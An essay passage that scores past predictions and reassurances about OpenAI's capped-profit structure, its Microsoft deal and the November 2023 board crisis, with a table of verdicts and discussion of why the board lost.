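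Irpan's post has the best list of specific worries from 2019. He was reporting other people's worries, mostly as questions, which can't turn out false. These critics deserve credit for spotting weak points, but less than if they had predicted that the structure would fail there.

Some later statements were more definite. Fortune (2023), whose reporters had seen documents on the new Microsoft deal that January, wrote that Altman's team would effectively have to hand control of OpenAI to Microsoft until OpenAI had repaid Microsoft's capital "and then some". In Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023), Sutskever said in April 2023 that OpenAI owed its investors and employees a limited sum and would become a nonprofit again once it had paid. Reassurances like his belong in the test because people relied on them when deciding whether to worry.

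### The scores

| Statement | Who and when | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cap might rise from 100 times to 1,000 | Critics described by Irpan, March 2019 | Mostly right | OpenAI first gave new investors lower multiples, then agreed to let Microsoft's largest cap grow every year, and in 2025 removed the caps. |
| Directors with stakes might take over the board | The same critics | Wrong | The pressure that defeated the board in 2023 came from people who were not on it. |
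| OpenAI might slide further towards an ordinary company | The same critics | Mostly right | The company now has ordinary uncapped shares, though the nonprofit still appoints its directors. |
| Staff would drift into work that Microsoft could use | Goertzel, July 2019 | Half right | OpenAI did turn to commercial work, but much of it went into its own products, which compete with Microsoft's. |
| Safety would get less and commercial products more | A commenter replying to EdoArad, July 2019 | Mostly right | The growth in products is plain, while the evidence on safety is good but disputed. |
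| Microsoft's terms had gutted the Charter | Amodei, privately, June 2019 | Half right | Microsoft got a veto over mergers, but nobody has ever invoked the assist clause. |
| Microsoft would effectively control OpenAI until OpenAI repaid it | Fortune, January 2023 | Half right | The board dismissed Altman without asking Microsoft, but Microsoft's job offer helped to reverse the decision. |
| The board's control was an adequate safeguard | A LessWrong commenter, 2020, and Altman, 2023 | Wrong | The board used its strongest power and gave way within five days. |
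| OpenAI could refuse any licence | Brockman, July 2019 | Perhaps right at first | Later contracts gave Microsoft standing rights to OpenAI's models. |
| OpenAI would license technology because a product would change its focus | OpenAI, July 2019 | Wrong | It launched a product eleven months later. |
| The new company would not change much internally | Clark, March 2019 | Right for about a year | OpenAI then started selling products, and Clark himself left at the end of 2020. |
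| OpenAI would pay off its investors and become a nonprofit again | Sutskever, April 2023 | Wrong | Ordinary shares have no limit at which OpenAI's obligation to investors ends. |

### Where the warnings were better or worse than they look

The warning about the cap held up well in the end, but it would have looked wrong in 2021, because Altman had just said that the cap was in single digits. OpenAI had also announced in 2019 that it might change the arrangement, so predicting a change was not especially bold. The critics expected OpenAI to replace a single cap with a larger one, but each investor negotiated its own. People were still getting this wrong in 2023. The subtitle of the LessWrong post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* tells readers that they have probably misunderstood the cap, as the author and the author's friends had. The author preferred to call OpenAI a company that tends to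 negotiate caps with its investors.

The fear about directors with financial stakes proved even less accurate. In April 2023 Sutskever, a founder and director, said that the founders other than Altman held equity. Seven months later he joined three outside directors in voting to dismiss Altman, although the dismissal put a very large share sale at risk. The rule that only a minority of directors could have a financial interest seems to have worked, and it held up better than the rest of the structure.

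The fairest test is whether OpenAI became an ordinary company, because people disagreed beforehand about whether it would. The LessWrong commenter who approved of the safeguards in 2020 thought that creating the partnership had dramatically lowered this risk. OpenAI's *Our structure* now describes conventional equity, with all shareholders gaining in proportion as the company's value rises, so the people who worried were closer to the truth. But the commenter may have been partly right, since without the partnership OpenAI might have become an ordinary company in 2019, with no charity left for two attorneys general to protect.

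Goertzel's theory about Microsoft was more interesting, but the commenter on the effective altruism forum, who worried about commercial products in general, made the better forecast. The evidence on safety comes from Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker investigation, quoted by Zvi. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its "superalignment" team, which was working on how to control AI much smarter than people. Four people who worked on or closely with the team said it got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. According to one researcher, most of that was on the oldest machines, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving the better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this. It dissolved the team in 2024.

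The two percentages may not be comparable. OpenAI was buying computers quickly, so 20% of what it had in mid-2023 would be a smaller share a year later. But its total would have had to grow at least tenfold for that 20% to become 2%. It is harder to say whether safety got less than it would have without Microsoft, since nobody has published comparable figures for 2019.

Amodei's complaint was hardly a forecast, because he was describing a contract in front of him. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. The figure is rhetorical, since most of the Charter's other promises did not change.

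Accounts differ on how Amodei learned about the veto. In the New Yorker's version, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and made a colleague confirm it. Altman says he doesn't remember this. Another version comes from Kevin Roose's reporting for The Atlantic in September 2026, which 龙 summarises in Chinese in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*. In that account, Amodei insisted that Microsoft should have no veto over a future acquisition of OpenAI, the most likely way to carry out the assist clause, and Altman told him that Microsoft would not agree. Both accounts could be true if they describe different weeks of the same negotiation.

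### Why the reassurances did so badly

None of the five reassurances still holds. This makes the pessimists look wiser than they were, because a warning with no deadline only has to come true once, while a reassurance has to hold every year. OpenAI grew from about a hundred employees to one of the most valuable companies in the world in seven years, so almost any promise that things would stay the same was going to fail.

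In an email to TechCrunch in March 2019, Clark said that Sutskever and Brockman led research and technology, "with Sam helping out on other aspects of management", and that everyone had worked together for a while. This may have been accurate at the time, but four years later most of the staff threatened to resign over Altman's firing.

Sutskever's reassurance had a problem from the start because Microsoft's largest cap was already due to grow every year, so the longer OpenAI took to pay, the more it might owe. OpenAI could still have paid everyone off as he described if it had become enormously profitable very soon.

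The most important failure was of Altman's assurance that the board could fire him. Guest and Meaker (2023), in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, recall what he told Bloomberg in June 2023: "The board can fire me, I think that's important." After the board fired him that November and he returned, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about existential risk, told them, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad."

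Ord's version is a little too strong, since the board did fire Altman. But the directors had no way to keep the company running without him, a problem the LessWrong commenter had overlooked in 2020. In 2023 the directors were as independent of the investors as the commenter had hoped, and they still lost the dispute over his firing.

### Whether anyone named the route

The board lost in November 2023 after it dismissed a popular chief executive, employees with valuable equity threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them all. No one has found a forecast of this sequence from before then on Hacker News, on the effective altruism forum or in legal commentary. One may exist in an overlooked comment, but if so, it had no visible influence on the debate.

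Irpan came close to predicting part of this. He had trouble imagining OpenAI as the next Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed in a fraud scandal, because in that case "they'd bleed AI talent so fast to every other lab". He saw the staff's power to destroy OpenAI by leaving as a protection against bad leadership, but he didn't foresee that they might use it to protect a leader from the board.

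The discussions of the Microsoft deal did not cover how the board might lose a fight. In the thread that EdoArad started, both commenters recommended a Hacker News thread where Brockman was answering questions. One was most interested in his remark that OpenAI might keep more of its technology private or reserve it for commercial use.

Weiss's analysis of informal control is the best legal account of the problem, but he wrote it after the events of 2023. A lawyer could have raised the general problem in 2019, but knowing that investors usually threaten to withhold money would not have led them to expect Microsoft's most powerful move in 2023, which was to offer jobs to OpenAI's staff.

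Much of the relevant information was public. OpenAI had announced the employees' equity in March 2019. Kahn reported that Sutskever had earned more than $1.9 million in 2016, when OpenAI was purely a charity, which indicated how expensive its researchers would be to replace. In 2020, Amodei and his colleagues showed that a group could leave together and build a rival laboratory.

Still, it would be unfair to expect critics to have foreseen all of this in 2019, when the equity was a speculative investment in a research laboratory with nothing to sell. Irpan thought investors would get nothing back if AGI didn't arrive soon, and hardly anyone on either side of the argument seems to have expected OpenAI to be worth $90 billion before it had built AGI. The staff had so much to lose in 2023 because of that valuation. By the spring of 2023, though, Microsoft was heavily committed to OpenAI, and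 a careful critic could have asked what would happen if the board and the staff disagreed.

In 2017, when OpenAI was short of money, its executives discussed what they called the "countries plan". Brockman and Sutskever had the idea of auctioning rights to OpenAI's future AGI among governments, including the United States and other major powers, according to 龙's summary of Roose. Amodei wrote to them that December that the plan would make an arms race worse. OpenAI says it briefly considered becoming an international project but never considered selling AGI to any country.

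Farrow and Marantz report in the New Yorker that the executives dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told them that Altman always seemed to worry more about losing staff than about the chance that a plan might cause a war between great powers. 龙 says the plan lapsed because Microsoft invested. That explanation fits the dates less well if the executives gave up the plan within weeks, as the New Yorker article suggests, because Microsoft didn't invest until July 2019.

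If Hedley is right, staff could already overrule the leadership when OpenAI was a charity and nobody owned shares, so equity may have made the 2023 revolt larger without being necessary for it. After the revolt, one LessWrong commenter suggested that capped equity might be worse than ordinary equity, since an employee whose shares are close to their cap gains nothing by waiting to sell. That is plausible, but the post on the profit cap could not explain how employee equity worked.

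By 20 November 2023, three days after the board dismissed Altman, one expert had told Anchorage Daily News (2023) that the board had underestimated his popularity. The venture capitalist Adam Struck said that Microsoft had acquired all of OpenAI's value "for essentially zero" and that Altman would now have "no limitations at Microsoft". Struck expected Altman to work at Microsoft, but two days later Altman was back at OpenAI.

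### Insiders and outsiders

Outsiders in 2019 could not have known about Microsoft's approval rights or the size of its profit cap, and they did not know about Karnofsky's objection or Altman's private pact with Brockman and Sutskever.

Much of this was still secret during the crisis. Fortune (2023) quoted Brenner, of New York University's Stern School of Business, who found it unusual that the people providing so much capital had no "voice or control or oversight". Ten months earlier the same magazine had reported that OpenAI was effectively handing Microsoft control. The contracts would have shown that Microsoft had no say in the dismissal but could veto some other decisions.

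Reading the contracts would not have helped critics much in predicting the events of November 2023. Microsoft's approval rights did not cover the choice of chief executive, and Microsoft needed no special contract to offer people jobs. Critics could have worked out the danger from public facts. The contracts were much more useful for predicting what happened in 2025, when OpenAI could not convert the company without Microsoft's consent.

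Insiders did have one advantage over public critics, because they knew Altman. Public critics wrote about caps, contracts and voting rules, so they had reason to expect a fight between directors and investors over money or safety. The actual fight began because four directors had stopped believing their chief executive, and the investors joined in afterwards. Amodei had been writing down times when he thought Altman had misled him. During the private test of GPT-3, for example, he asked Altman for a list of approved customers and later said he had found a longer one that Altman had not mentioned. Sutskever was never a close friend of Amodei's, but he came to a similar conclusion in 2023.

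Amodei's notes come closer to the reason the board gave for the crisis than anything else written before it. But they became public only after everyone knew the outcome, and Amodei heads a rival company. Journalists also had little reason to look for notes by colleagues who trusted Altman and expected no trouble.
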